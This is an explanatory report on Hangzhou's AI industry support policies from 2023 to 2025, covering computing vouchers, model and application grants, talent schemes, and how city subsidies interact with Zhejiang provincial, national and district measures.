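# Hangzhou's support measures for the AI industry, 2023 to 2025, and their coordination with Zhejiang province

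## The policy documents and the offices responsible for them

Hangzhou's city government subsidises artificial intelligence (AI) firms and the companies that buy their services. Hangzhou is the capital of Zhejiang province, on China's east coast, and home to the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba, the model developer DeepSeek and the robot maker Unitree. The city set out its support in three documents between 2023 and 2025: a set of opinions in 2023, a set of measures in July 2024, and a plan in June 2025, which it had released as a draft for comment that April. Under these documents, firms can claim part of the cost of renting computing power, developing AI models and registering them with the national internet regulator, using AI in industry, and recruiting specialists.

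Before this series of policy documents, Hangzhou had already offered up to 30 million yuan per project for open AI platforms, computing hardware, core algorithms and operating systems, as Dai reported in *Hangzhou dangles up to 30 million yuan in AI subsidies*. In December 2020 the city also set a target of 250 billion yuan for the size of its AI industry by 2025, according to the Hangzhou Science and Technology Bureau's compilation of city innovation policies, *杭州市科技创新政策选编（2024）* (2024).

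### Why a city has its own AI policy

China has several tiers of government, each with its own budget and departments. Hangzhou is one tier below Zhejiang province and one tier above its own thirteen districts and counties. An office at one tier usually has a counterpart at the next. The Zhejiang Department of Economy and Information Technology (the Provincial Department) is responsible for the province's industry policy, and the Hangzhou Bureau of Economy and Information Technology (the City Bureau) is responsible for the city's. The province and the city also each have a Development and Reform Commission, which handles general economic planning.

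Lower levels of government cite the policies of higher levels and rewrite them. In February 2025 the government of Binjiang, a district of Hangzhou with many technology firms, issued *关于推动经济高质量发展的若干政策（2025年版）* (2025), its economic policy for the year. The district based it on a provincial notice and a city notice with nearly the same title, then added its own budget line of 1.82 billion yuan for science and innovation. Other cities in Zhejiang do the same. In August 2025 the government office of Wenzhou, a city on the province's southern coast, issued *温州市加快人工智能创新发展的若干政策举措（2025—2027年）* (2025), its own version of the AI measures the province had issued that May.

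Hangzhou budgeted 11.21 billion yuan for education, science and talent in 2024, according to the science bureau's compilation: 5.42 billion for research platforms and universities, 4.79 billion for attracting and training people, and 1 billion for technology transfer, young technology firms and research grants. None of these budget lines is specific to AI, so they indicate the scale of the city's resources but not how much it spent on the industry.

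Income tax relief for research spending is national policy, which Hangzhou can only promise to apply in full. The city also doesn't control model filing, the registration of a generative AI model with the Cyberspace Administration of China. It can refund some of a firm's filing costs and help with the paperwork, but it cannot approve the filing.

### What each kind of document binds anyone to do

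Hangzhou uses several labels for its policy papers, but distinguishes between them only loosely. Opinions (意见) mostly give direction, setting out goals, priorities and the office in charge. Measures (措施) list subsidies, with a rate, a ceiling and a responsible office for most items. A plan (方案) sets targets and divides up the work. In November 2022, the city adopted a plan for bringing research results to market, with targets up to 2026. The funding was covered in a separate set of measures, which the city's science and finance bureaus issued under a 2022 file number. The 2025 AI plan combines tasks and subsidies in one document.

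The duties in all three documents fall on officials. The General Office, the city government's secretariat, issued the *支持人工智能全产业链高质量发展的若干措施* (2024) as a notice instructing district and county governments, city departments and other city bodies to carry out the measures. The measures place no obligation on a firm that does not apply. Roughly speaking, a firm that does apply can hold the city to offering a scheme but not to making a particular payment, because every sum in the measures is a maximum and officials choose the winners of several awards by competition.

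A consultation draft (征求意见稿) is not binding. It shows what officials were considering when they published it, and they may change any of it before adoption. Hangzhou's draft of April 2025 circulated widely and in full, and it is easy to cite its terms as if they were law.

### The 2023 Document

The first of the three is the General Office's document No. 55 of 2023 ("the 2023 Document"), whose title translates as "Implementation Opinions on Accelerating the Innovative Development of the AI Industry". AI was one of several favoured industries for which the city was writing policy that year. The science bureau's list also includes documents on green energy (No. 53), new materials (No. 54) and high-end equipment (No. 56).

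Hangzhou outlined its aims for AI in August 2023. The city planned to become a low-cost area for computing power, a source of models for the rest of the country and a centre for sharing data, with the industry's basic ecosystem in place by 2025. The 2025 draft repeats these phrases almost word for word, so the strategy changed less over this period than the funding amounts did.

Computing vouchers refund part of what a firm pays to rent computing power. Their original budget under the 2023 Document is unconfirmed. The only firm evidence is that a year later the city "raised" the annual total to 250 million yuan, so the original budget was lower than that.

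### The 2024 Measures

The General Office issued the 2024 Measures (document No. 40 of 2024) on 18 July 2024. They took effect on 19 August and run until 31 December 2027. Their full title is "Several Measures to Support High-Quality Development of the Full AI Industry Chain". The full chain means every stage of production, from chips, servers and data through models to the applications that customers use. The links the city said it wanted to build up include high-performance chips, fast optical networks, liquid-cooled servers, algorithms, and datasets that combine text with images or sound.

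The 2024 Measures have fourteen clauses in five parts:

- computing facilities (clauses 1 to 3), with research grants, interest subsidies on loans for data centres, and the vouchers;
- models (4 to 6), with support for filing, open-source communities and competitions;
- use in the wider economy (7 and 8), chiefly manufacturing;
- the industry chain itself (9 to 11), meaning clusters of suppliers, recruitment of companies, industrial parks and investment funds;
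- talent (12 to 14).

The City Bureau led the 2024 Measures and was among the offices responsible for thirteen of the fourteen clauses. The science bureau alone was responsible for the first clause, on research into computing technology. For some clauses, the City Bureau shared the work with the city Communist Party committee's offices for finance, internet regulation and talent. The 2024 Measures were therefore, in effect, an industry office's policy that included other offices where the City Bureau lacked the authority or the money.

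The 2024 Measures apparently did not replace the 2023 Document, so Hangzhou most likely had two AI policies in force from August 2024. The 2024 Measures contain no repeal clause, and the science bureau included both documents in its August 2024 compilation of existing policy. Stronger evidence is that the 2025 draft of the new plan proposed repealing both, which would have been pointless if the 2023 Document were no longer in force. Under the 2024 Measures, a firm covered by two city policies for the same thing gets the better terms, but only once.

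### From the 2025 Draft to the 2025 Plan

In April 2025 the city published a consultation draft of a third document, *杭州市建设人工智能产业发展高地实施方案（2025年版）* (2025), a plan for making Hangzhou a "highland", or leading centre, of AI industry. This 2025 Draft had sixteen tasks and eighteen support policies. It was unfinished, with asterisks in place of the targets for computing capacity and revenue, a blank starting date, and task group numbers that skipped from four to six.

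News reports differed on the status of the 2025 Draft. *杭州提出将人工智能重点企业纳入上市重点培育名单* (2025), on the news site Huanqiu, correctly described it as a draft for comment. *Hangzhou invests over 100 bn yuan to boost AI industry* (2025), published on a city news site and dated 16 April, incorrectly said that Hangzhou had already "rolled out" the plan, with sixteen support measures, the same as the number of tasks in the 2025 Draft. Its headline is also inaccurate, since the 100 billion yuan was a target for the combined size of investment funds directed at AI, including private and bank money, not a sum the city was about to invest.

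The draft was much broader than the 2024 Measures. It covered hospitals, scientific research, satellites and the training of engineers, and it gave each of the thirteen districts and counties a role. Yuhang, for instance, was to work on brain-inspired computing and smart devices, and Xihu on cloud computing, foundation models and open-source software. The draft's many small targets for the year included ten AI projects in the city's research programme, two model industrial parks, and thirty new investment projects worth over 100 million yuan each.

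Under two of the new plan's closing provisions, the city's Development and Reform Commission would have taken over the lead from the City Bureau, and both the 2023 Document and the 2024 Measures would have lapsed when the plan took effect. The drafters gave no reason for the change of lead. It may reflect the plan's wider scope, since a general planning body is better placed than an industry bureau to direct work in health, data and research.

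Hangzhou released the final version, the 2025 Plan, on 4 June 2025, four days after the province's own AI measures took effect. It had grown to seventeen initiatives and twenty support policies, according to *Hangzhou unveils 20 new AI policies to build national innovation hub* (2025) on the city government's English-language site. The title had changed slightly, from a highland of AI industry to an "innovation highland" (*Hangzhou rolls out 20 new policies to build artificial intelligence hub*, 2025). The city also added the missing targets. Computing capacity was to double from 25 to 50 EFLOPS, according to Xinhua's *Hangzhou unveils plan to build AI innovation hub* (2025). One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second.

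| | 2025 Draft (April) | 2025 Plan (June) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and support policies | 16 and 18 | 17 and 20 |
| Computing capacity by end of 2025 | left blank | 50 EFLOPS |
| World-class foundation models | 2 | 2 |
| Models for particular industries | 25 or more | more than 25 |
| Revenue of the core AI industry | left blank | more than 390 billion yuan |
| Core AI firms | 700 | more than 700 |
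| Funds directed at AI | more than 100 billion yuan | 100 billion yuan |
| Lead office | city Development and Reform Commission | unconfirmed |
| 2023 Document and 2024 Measures | repealed | unconfirmed |

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build, such as Alibaba's Qwen. An industry model serves one field, such as medicine or finance. The 700 firms are "key AI enterprises" in the city's English announcement, but in the 2025 Draft they are core AI firms above designated size, meaning firms large enough to be included in official industry statistics (for an industrial firm, revenue of at least 20 million yuan a year). If the final plan kept that definition, the target excludes most start-ups. The draft's revenue target had the same restriction. Revenue of 390 billion yuan across 700 firms would average about 557 million yuan per firm, so a few very large companies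 probably account for much of the total.

The deadline was also short, with nearly all the targets due at the end of 2025, less than seven months after the release. A subsidy scheme alone could not double a city's computing capacity in that time, so the city was presumably counting on data centres already under construction.

It is unclear whether Hangzhou adopted the repeal and the change of lead office. The city's announcements and Xinhua's report cover targets and headline sums but do not mention a lead office or the fate of the earlier documents. The final plan kept so much of the draft that both provisions may well have survived, but the number of tasks and policies changed between April and June, so this cannot be assumed. The difference for firms is smaller than it looks. If the 2024 Measures survived, they run to the end of 2027, and the rule against double payment would stop firms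 from collecting twice for the same expense. If they were repealed, most of their subsidies would probably have continued under the new plan, because the draft included many of them with little change.

In December 2025 Hangzhou raised its ambition again, to becoming China's "first city" for AI innovation. The city's Party committee set this goal as part of its priorities for the five-year plan that begins in 2026, according to Zheng (郑, 2025), in *杭州金投：探索“人工智能创新发展第一城”的杭州路径*, a feature in the newspaper *Zhejiang Daily*. *Hangzhou seeks to become China's leading AI innovation hub* (2025) wrongly attributes the goal to a plenary session of the city government. The general economic policies that Hangzhou presented on 28 February 2026 included new figures for AI: computing capacity above 70 EFLOPS and more than ten showcase uses, according to the news item *Hangzhou* (2026).

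## What the city pays for: computing, models, applications and talent

The computing voucher is the only one of Hangzhou's AI subsidies with its own published annual budget. For the others, the city set a rate, a ceiling or a number of winners, but no total budget. The 2025 Draft is the only source for most of the 2025 terms.

### Computing vouchers

Hangzhou gives computing vouchers to firms that rent computing power. Under the 2024 Measures, firms can use the new vouchers only for data centres that fit the city's layout plan and suppliers that have joined its scheme for matching buyers with computing capacity.

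The refund is up to 30% of the contract when a firm trains or runs models on domestic hardware, and up to 20% when it uses other hardware. Firms that use a registered multimodal foundation model (one that handles images or sound as well as text) to sell model services or build AI agents also get up to 30%. The clause sets no hardware condition for these firms, so they could apparently claim the higher rate on imported chips.

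Most firms can claim no more than 8 million yuan a year, which lowers the effective rate on large contracts. The maximum refunds work out as follows:

| Contract for the year | Domestic hardware | Other hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million yuan | 3 million (30%) | 2 million (20%) |
| 26.7 million yuan | 8 million (30%) | 5.3 million (20%) |
| 40 million yuan | 8 million (20%) | 8 million (20%) |
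| 100 million yuan | 8 million (8%) | 8 million (8%) |

The extra money for choosing domestic hardware peaks at about 2.7 million yuan, on a contract of 26.7 million, and falls to zero at 40 million. A firm that spends more than that gets 8 million whichever chips it uses, so the voucher gives only small and medium-sized buyers a reason to try domestic hardware.

The city can relax the cap for firms that make generative multimodal foundation models, and the 2024 Measures set no other limit for them. These exceptions could use up much of the annual budget of 250 million yuan, which covers only about 31 firms at the normal cap. If officials waived the cap for one developer with a 200-million-yuan training contract and paid the full 30%, that firm would receive 60 million yuan, nearly a quarter of the budget.

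*涌金楼丨这笔token账，杭州出手了* (祝 and 郑, 2026) reports that the original voucher budget for small and medium-sized firms in 2023 was 50 million yuan, which would make the 2024 increase fivefold. The 50 million figure comes from a news report published three years later, not from the 2023 Document.

Some English-language coverage overstates the later budget. *Hangzhou unveils 20 new AI policies to build national innovation hub* describes a 10-billion-yuan voucher programme over four years. The correct figure is 1 billion, which matches Xinhua's report and the annual budget of 250 million. The error probably arose in translation, because Chinese counts large numbers in units of 100 million (亿) and writes 1 billion as "10亿". A 10-billion programme would cost 2.5 billion yuan a year, more than a fifth of the city's 2024 budget for education, science and talent.

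The announcements also give a maximum refund of 60%, twice the city's 2024 rate, but this is a combined figure and the city's share of it is unconfirmed. The equivalent maximum in the 2025 Draft was 45%, for firms that used a national voucher as well as the city's.

The draft would also have extended the city voucher to cover model services as well as computing, such as paying to use another company's model. The refund would have been based on what a firm actually spent under its contract, so that no firm could sign a large contract, use only part of it and claim for the full amount.

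Hangzhou has since extended this kind of help to much smaller users. A June 2026 city plan for one-person companies lets them claim up to 10 million yuan a year in vouchers, as 张 and 徐 (2026) reported in *杭州探索设立OPC“AI产品体验券”*. At a 30% rate, a company would need to spend about 33 million yuan on computing and models to reach that cap, so the cap will rarely affect a one-person company.

A pilot in September 2026 offered support closer to the scale of such businesses. The city's talent service centre offered people working in 35 student start-up parks a free 500-yuan card, according to 张 (2026), in *免费发放Token卡 这笔“AI水电费”杭州为你买单*. The cards pay for tokens, the units in which AI services measure and bill usage, on an office assistant from Alibaba's Qwen. The centre said a ten-person start-up commonly spends several thousand yuan a month on tokens, so ten cards might last the team a month or two.

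### Loan interest and research grants

Besides offering vouchers for renting computing capacity, the city subsidises loans for new computing centres. Under the 2024 Measures, a centre qualifies if the government has included it in its layout plan and total investment is at least 50 million yuan. A partner bank lends at a preferential rate, and the city then pays up to 1.5 percentage points of the interest, up to half of the project's interest bill and 10 million yuan per firm per year.

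A loan of 200 million yuan at 4% incurs 8 million a year in interest. The city could pay 3 million of that, which would cut the effective rate to 2.5%. The limit of half the interest only reduces the subsidy when the bank charges less than 3%. A firm reaches the annual cap with a loan of about 667 million yuan, so the subsidy is useful even for a large data centre.

The city also encouraged banks to accept servers as collateral, which helps firms that own little besides their hardware. The 2025 Draft kept the rates and caps but opened the scheme to any compliant computing project, including those outside the government's plan. It also proposed letting these projects apply for money from local government bonds.

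A firm that receives a national or provincial grant for research on computing technology can get another 25% of that amount from Hangzhou, up to 5 million yuan. The draft extended this top-up to core AI technology in general and added two grants for the city's own research projects. Projects chosen by competition could get up to 20% of their spending, capped at 3 million yuan, and major projects that the city designs itself or puts out as open challenges could get up to 10 million yuan.

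### Models

The smallest model subsidy is a one-off payment of up to 500,000 yuan to firms that have completed model filing, based on what they spent on testing the model and related costs. The 2025 Draft repeated this offer unchanged. The payment lowers the cost of complying with national rules, but a firm whose filing fails gets nothing, so the city does not share that risk.

Developers publish open-source models for others to download and adapt. The 2024 Measures offered awards of 200,000 to 1 million yuan to as many as ten firms, chosen for downloads, performance rankings and contributions to the open-source community. A round of awards could therefore cost the city at most 10 million yuan, or 4% of the annual voucher budget.

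The draft also proposed letting individuals win these awards. It set aside vouchers for open-source communities, which would use them to give developers free computing, data and models. Xihu (West Lake) district has since paid out 26.85 million yuan of its own computing vouchers for such communities, as 项, 胡 and 郑 reported in *“算力券”“模型券”精准滴灌* (2026). That is more than two and a half times the maximum for a round of the city's awards.

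The draft also proposed that government bodies and state-owned firms give priority to AI products built on open-source models. For a young company, a contract with a city department could easily be worth more than a 1-million-yuan award, though the draft set no purchasing target.

The largest single grant, up to 50 million yuan, is for training a foundation model. *Hangzhou unveils 20 new AI policies to build national innovation hub* gives the same maximum per project for core technology and model development, so the adopted plan kept the draft's ceiling. The conditions are known only from the 2025 Draft. The developer must own the core technology and have completed the national filing, and a recognised outside evaluator must find that the model performs at a leading international level. The city would then refund part of the training cost to the organisation that led the work. The draft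 doesn't give the percentage, so the grant can't be calculated from the training budget alone.

These conditions are hard to reconcile with the first task in the same draft, which was to support basic and disruptive research on large models, including a mechanism for sharing the cost of trial and error. The 50-million grant pays only for a model that has already succeeded, so a developer has to find the money for training first and bears the whole loss if the model turns out mediocre. The grant therefore mostly helps firms that can already afford to train a leading model, unless other firms can borrow against the prospect of winning it.

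The draft set less demanding requirements for developers of industry models. Each year the city would choose up to ten influential models and refund part of their development costs, up to 5 million yuan each. If ten models received the maximum, the city would pay 50 million yuan a year, the same as for one foundation model.

### Applications

In 2024 the city's support for using AI was mainly for factories. The 2024 Measures offered awards each year for up to five AI solutions that achieved a first use in a branch of manufacturing. The wording is unclear about whether the 5 million yuan ceiling applies to each winner or to all five together, so the annual maximum could be either 5 million or 25 million yuan.

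A second scheme funded manufacturing innovation centres, which develop technology for a whole industry and help firms test products before mass production. A centre in one of the city's chosen "future industries" could recover up to half of its approved spending, capped at 5 million yuan a year for three years. To qualify, it needed an established research team and investment of at least 10 million yuan.

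The 2025 Draft invited companies and public institutions in any field to describe a problem and work on it with an AI firm. The city would pick up to five of these joint projects a year and pay the lead organisation up to 30% of the investment, to a maximum of 5 million yuan. Up to ten finished applications with notable results could receive a grant on the same terms. At the full 30% rate, a project would reach the maximum with an investment of about 16.7 million yuan. Fifteen maximum grants would cost the city 75 million yuan a year.

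Paying for joint projects before the results are in is a significant change from the 2024 awards, which rewarded successful first uses. A hospital or factory that has never used AI faces most of its costs at the start, when it doesn't know whether the system will work, so a prize paid after success does little to reduce those costs or that risk.

The draft also contained several narrower grants for products, data and shared facilities:

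| Who could claim under the 2025 Draft | What the city would pay | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of smart devices and equipment, up to 5 products a year | 5% of the product's annual sales | 3 million yuan per firm |
| Publishers of open datasets, up to 5 a year | up to 30% of the cost | 1 million yuan, or 2 million for multimodal data |
| National pilot bases for AI in industry | 20% of new fixed investment | 20 million yuan over three years |
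| Platforms offering services such as product testing | part of their running costs | 2 million yuan a year |
| AI firms insuring their research | the premium | 500,000 yuan |

Unlike the other measures, the device grant rewards sales that have already happened, and a product needs 60 million yuan in sales in a year to earn the full amount. Officials would also judge candidates partly on market share, so the money would tend to go to the products that need it least.

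By 2026 the city had a simpler voucher scheme for ordinary manufacturers. The City Bureau refunds 20% of what a manufacturer spends on industrial AI agents, data management, smart hardware or security software, up to 200,000 yuan a year, according to 汪 and 马 (2026), in *制造业“专用补贴券”来了*. For subscriptions, it covers only the first year. Almost any manufacturer registered in Hangzhou with a clean credit record can apply, and the bureau pays on a first-come basis until the money runs out. A small factory is far more likely to get this money than to win one of five annual awards, but the voucher covers only existing products and offers little to anyone trying something new.

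### Talent

Hangzhou supports AI specialists through its existing talent schemes. The West Lake Pearl programme (西湖明珠工程) recruits leading specialists and their teams, and the 2024 Measures gave AI its own track in it, so that AI candidates would compete with each other instead of with candidates in other fields. The 2025 Draft kept the track and promised it a larger share of places.

Under the draft, senior foreign experts could also receive up to 600,000 yuan a year in salary support, and highly qualified people returning from overseas could receive up to 5 million yuan for a start-up or research project that passed a review. Hangzhou has supported returning entrepreneurs since 2001, according to *From Policy to Ecosystem* (Li and Fang, 2025). Xinhua confirmed that the adopted plan includes subsidies to attract AI talent from around the world, but gave no amounts.

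The more unusual measure lets selected firms certify their own staff as "talent", an official status in Chinese cities. Under the 2024 Measures, promising AI companies were to receive this right. The draft added detail under the slogan "the firm certifies, the government honours" (企业认定、政府认账) and listed what should count as evidence: pay, how often others cite a person's code, influence in major open-source communities, and experience of training models on clusters of thousands of processors. The province has its own talent criteria, but Hangzhou's list suits engineers whose best work is not published in academic journals.

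Talent status is valuable mainly because other schemes require it. Hangzhou divides its recognised talent into lettered classes. In 2025 a technology corridor in the west of the city invited applications from early-stage projects testing whether a research result could become a product. The *杭州城西科创大走廊2025年优秀概念验证项目征集公告* (2025) generally required project leaders to hold class D status or higher, or equivalent standing. 张 and 徐 reported that the city's 2026 plan for one-person companies offers qualifying founders recognition as high-level talent and separately reserves rental housing for some of them.

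It is unclear which class a firm could award, or whether its certificate would carry every benefit of the ordinary status. Neither the 2024 Measures nor the draft sets a quota or provides for an audit of firms' choices. An employer knows better than an official which of its engineers are good. It also gains from certifying generously, because the government pays for benefits that help the firm keep its staff.

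The city spends less on local training and relies more on encouragement. It urged firms to set up joint AI institutes and training bases with local universities. The draft added financial support for joint graduate programmes with leading foreign institutions and set a target of 200 new "outstanding engineers" during 2025. The 2024 Measures also let winners of AI competitions held in Hangzhou apply for talent status.

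### The draft's safety clause

The 2025 Draft ends with a short clause on safety, which has no counterpart in the 2024 Measures. It proposes that the city explore a "development-first" system of AI safety governance. New AI technologies and kinds of business would get an observation period and a tolerance period, and officials would update their approach as the technology and its risks changed. The stated purpose is to leave enough room for innovation.

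This would presumably mean local inspectors watch a new product for a while before imposing rules or penalties. The draft doesn't specify how long that period lasts, who decides when it ends, or what kind of harm would cut it short. It calls for work on standards for data, algorithms, networks and content, but sets no deadline and assigns no office to write them. Any leniency would not extend to national requirements such as model filing.

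The same clause covers the protection of AI specialists and the "orderly" movement of talent between employers, without defining "orderly". The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, which may explain why the drafters put talent movement next to algorithm standards.

Hangzhou's announcements of the 2025 Plan don't mention the clause, so it is unconfirmed whether the city adopted it. The idea of lighter early supervision does appear in some form in a separate 2026 plan for one-person companies. That plan includes trials of "sandbox" regulation, in which businesses test new products under relaxed rules while officials watch, but the trials cover only market regulation.

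## How city support fits with provincial, national and district policy

The Zhejiang Provincial People's Government published *Several Measures to Support the Innovation and Development of Artificial Intelligence* (the Provincial Measures) in May 2025, ten months after Hangzhou issued the 2024 Measures. The Provincial Measures have 27 clauses and leave much of the spending to cities and districts. They took effect on 31 May 2025 and expire on 31 December 2027, the same day the city's 2024 Measures expire.

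### Who does what at the provincial level

The provincial Development and Reform Commission leads the policy as a whole and eleven of its clauses, including those on computing vouchers, the siting of computing centres and open-source models. The Provincial Department leads three clauses, on industrial clusters, the development of firms, and public cloud services, and has a supporting role in nine more. The Communist Party's provincial Organization Department handles most of the talent policy.

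This arrangement suggests another reason why the 2025 Draft would have moved the lead in Hangzhou from the City Bureau to the city's Development and Reform Commission. The provincial commission's direct counterpart would then have been in charge of the city's plan.

Hangzhou is the only city whose government has a named role in the Provincial Measures. It shares responsibility for two clauses, one on open-source communities and one on "chip-model linkage", which means adapting domestic chips and large models to each other. Hangzhou hosts ModelScope, a large site for sharing open models, so the province could hardly carry out the open-source clause without the city.

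The province wants its core AI firms above designated size to have combined revenue of more than 1 trillion yuan by 2027 and 1.2 trillion by 2030. Hangzhou's 2025 target of 390 billion yuan is 39% of the province's 2027 target. English versions of the 2027 figure are unreliable. *Anchoring Trillion-Dollar Industry Zhejiang Builds Artificial Intelligence Development Hub* (2025) has the right number in its text but the wrong currency in its headline. A machine translation of the Provincial Measures gives the target as 100 trillion yuan, and Global Times' *Zhejiang releases measures to support AI industry* (2025) converts a trillion yuan into 13.85 million US dollars, which is too low by a factor of 10,000.

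In January 2026 the Provincial Department and four other provincial departments issued a plan for AI terminals, which are devices with built-in AI, such as smart glasses, robots and connected cars. The plan targets revenue of more than 500 billion yuan from larger firms in this sector in 2027, with Hangzhou, Ningbo and Jiaxing as the core cities, according to *Zhejiang to advance AI terminal industry*.

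City and provincial support for such devices was already complementary in 2025. The 2025 Draft proposed including smart devices in the trade-in subsidy for consumer goods, and a month later the province included several kinds, with a subsidy of 15% of the price, up to 2,000 yuan per item. For a 2,000 yuan pair of smart glasses, the buyer would save 300 yuan and the manufacturer could receive up to 100 yuan from the draft's sales grant.

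### Provincial ceilings, local money

The Provincial Measures support computing vouchers in localities "with conditions", which in practice means those that can afford them. The vouchers can cover up to 30% of a firm's actual contract spending on domestic computing and up to 10% on other computing. An 8 million yuan cap also applies, though it is unclear whether it covers both rates or only the second. Localities can also issue vouchers for model services, up to 30% and 5 million yuan, and for training data, up to 30% and 2 million yuan.

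The province pays part of the cost. A consultation draft of its general economic policy for 2025, *关于推动经济高质量发展的若干政策（2025年版）*, promised "some support" from the provincial budget for local vouchers, without giving an amount. The Provincial Measures also offer research grants of up to 10 million yuan for a major project. Hangzhou tops up such grants by 25%, so a firm that received the full 10 million from the province could get another 2.5 million from the city.

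Under both the 2024 Measures and the 2025 Draft, Hangzhou shares the cost of most subsidies, including the voucher, with its districts and counties, so a district may already be paying part of what a firm sees as city support.

Wenzhou's August 2025 policy sets its rates at the same provincial ceilings, 30% and 10%, but limits each organisation to 500,000 yuan a year, one-sixteenth of Hangzhou's normal cap. A firm in Wenzhou reaches the cap with a domestic computing contract of about 1.7 million yuan, compared with 26.7 million in Hangzhou. The provincial rates are therefore a poor guide to how much help a firm will get. Wenzhou's vouchers are also open to universities and research institutes, while Hangzhou's 2024 vouchers are only for companies. Wenzhou's districts write the detailed rules and make the payments, with some money from the city.

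Hangzhou's rate for non-domestic hardware is harder to reconcile with the provincial policy. The 2024 Measures pay up to 20%, twice the ceiling the province later set, and the 2025 Draft kept that rate. Whether the 2025 Plan lowered the rate is unconfirmed, because the city's announcements give only one combined maximum for all vouchers.

Two of the draft's closing provisions support different voucher rates. One gives a firm the better terms when policies overlap, which favours 20%, while the other requires the city to follow any change in higher-level policy, which could mean 10%. The Provincial Measures set no penalty for exceeding the voucher rates, so Hangzhou could probably have kept its 20% if it covered the difference itself.

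### Combining city and national vouchers

The national voucher (国家智能券) helps companies, universities and research institutes buy computing, model or data services. According to the 2025 Draft, it covers 30% of spending on domestic computing and 10% on other computing. The provincial ceilings are the same, and the province encourages local vouchers for the same three kinds of service. The province most likely took its rates from the national scheme.

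Under the draft, a firm that qualified for both the city and national vouchers could get 45% back on domestic computing and 25% on other computing, less than the 60% and 30% it would get if the two vouchers were added together. The city would in effect add 15 percentage points to the national voucher in both cases. At 15%, the city's annual budget of 250 million yuan would support about 1.67 billion yuan of computing contracts, compared with about 833 million yuan at 30%.

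Some districts have considered adding a third layer of support. Shangcheng, a district in central Hangzhou, proposed in a consultation draft (*上城区打造人工智能先导区若干政策措施*) to match the city's payment in full, up to 5 million yuan per firm per year. Whether Shangcheng adopted the match is unconfirmed.

For a contract of 10 million yuan, the maximum refunds under these rules are as follows. The last row assumes that Shangcheng matches only the city's 15%, not the national money.

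| Rules applied | Domestic hardware | Other hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Wenzhou's 2025 policy | 0.5 million yuan | 0.5 million yuan |
| Provincial ceilings | 3 million | 1 million |
| Hangzhou's 2024 Measures | 3 million | 2 million |
| 2025 Draft, city and national vouchers | 4.5 million | 2.5 million |
| The same, with Shangcheng's match | 6 million | 4 million |

The draft limits a firm's city voucher claims to 8 million yuan a year but adds the word "combined" (叠加) in brackets, which makes the limit ambiguous for larger contracts. On a domestic contract worth 40 million yuan, the two vouchers would come to 18 million, including 6 million from the city. The firm would receive the full 18 million if the cap covers only the city's share, but only 8 million if it covers the combined amount, the same as from the city voucher alone.

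### Where the 60% comes from

*Hangzhou rolls out 20 new policies to build artificial intelligence hub* calls the 2025 Plan's 60% a "comprehensive" subsidy but doesn't break it down. At least three combinations would produce it for domestic computing:

- 30% from the national voucher and 30% from the city, if the final plan let firms add the two in full;
- 30% from the national voucher, 15% from the city and 15% from a district, if the final plan kept the draft's rates and counted a match like Shangcheng's;
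- 30% from the city and 30% from a district, without the national voucher.

The first is the simplest explanation, because Hangzhou announced the 60% for the whole city, while the other two combinations depend on districts agreeing to match the payment. But it would mean that the city doubled its contribution to combined claims from 15% to 30% between April and June 2025. None of the three would make 60% the normal rate for a firm that rents non-domestic hardware.

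Other Chinese cities also combine vouchers. In July 2025 Shanghai's economy and information technology commission issued *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施*, under which the city covers up to 30% of computing rental costs and recommends recipients for the national voucher. Shanghai and its districts can together raise the subsidy to as much as 100% for up to a year, compared with Hangzhou's 60%.

### When policies overlap

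In Hangzhou, a firm eligible for support under more than one policy gets the better terms, but only once (从优、就高、不重复). The Provincial Measures have a closely similar rule. Firms can combine vouchers only where officials explicitly provide for it, as the 2025 Draft did for national funding and Shangcheng's draft did by calling its matching subsidy "extra".

Binjiang district's May 2024 policy, *关于进一步推动集成电路和算力产业高质量发展的若干政策*, shows how the ordinary rule works. The district offered up to 50% of the cost of using the Hangzhou AI Computing Centre, capped at 1 million yuan a year. If a firm has a 2 million yuan contract there that also qualifies for the city's 30%, the district's offer is worth 1 million and the city's 600,000, so the firm gets only the larger amount, 1 million. On a 10 million yuan contract, the district's offer is still worth 1 million but the city's is worth 3 million, so the firm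 gets 3 million. The two offers are equal for a contract of about 3.3 million yuan.

Binjiang's amounts already include any provincial and city money, so on the smaller contract the district might need to add only 400,000 yuan to the city's payment.

In March 2026 Binjiang district introduced its own 60% subsidy for one-person AI companies, according to *算力补贴“无感”到账，AI创业“轻装”上阵* (孟, 肖 and 涂, 2026). The rate is the same as the city's headline figure, but the district runs this scheme separately, with Alibaba Cloud. Eligible firms don't have to apply, because the district pays the subsidy as credit in their cloud accounts.

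Xihu district also has its own vouchers. 项, 胡 and 郑 reported that it has paid 16.6 million yuan in computing subsidies since 2024, in 75 awards to small and medium-sized firms. The average award was about 221,000 yuan, far below the city's cap of 8 million. 项, 胡 and 郑 credit Xihu with introducing Hangzhou's first district-level computing and model vouchers in March 2025, but Binjiang's policy had offered both ten months earlier.

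Shangcheng has since begun supporting individuals. In September 2026 it launched a discount scheme for AI coding tools with the model developer Zhipu, as 刘, 朱 and colleagues (2026) reported in *从算力券到全民token普惠*. Anyone who works or studies in Hangzhou can get 51% off an annual plan, while firms registered in Shangcheng get 55% off a team plan, generally up to 1 million yuan per firm. The discount combines public money with a price cut by Zhipu, so it isn't comparable with a voucher funded entirely by government. The district is also subsidizing people across the whole city, which makes sense if it wants to attract developers to Shangcheng before they start companies.

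### Limits on new computing centres

The province has more control over where computing centres go than over voucher rates. The Provincial Measures apply the national "East Data, West Computing" (东数西算) project, which directs large data centres to designated hubs. In principle, nobody may build a large or very large computing centre in Zhejiang outside those hubs, and local governments and state-owned firms may not invest in small ones. If a project breaks national or provincial plans, officials at every level must refuse to register it or process its network connection, and it loses access to every subsidy.

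To work within these limits, the 2025 Draft proposed that Hangzhou secure capacity at the national hubs for training foundation models, in what it called "computing enclaves" (算力飞地). It also proposed improving the high-speed optical links between the hubs and the city. Training suits remote hubs because it can run for weeks without a user waiting for a reply. Applications such as self-driving cars need faster responses, so Binjiang's 2024 policy encouraged smaller centres close to users.

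The enclaves may also help explain how Hangzhou planned to double its computing capacity to 50 EFLOPS during 2025 while the province was restricting new centres. The draft's target covered capacity that the city "puts on the market", which could include machines located elsewhere, though it is unclear whether the city counted them. The restriction also allows exceptions, and the province's own draft economic policy for 2025 called for five clusters of 10,000 processors each.

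These limits also affect the city's loan subsidy. The 2025 Draft would have opened the subsidy to any "compliant" project, but once the Provincial Measures took effect, compliance included following provincial plans, so the change would probably have opened it to fewer projects than it first appeared.

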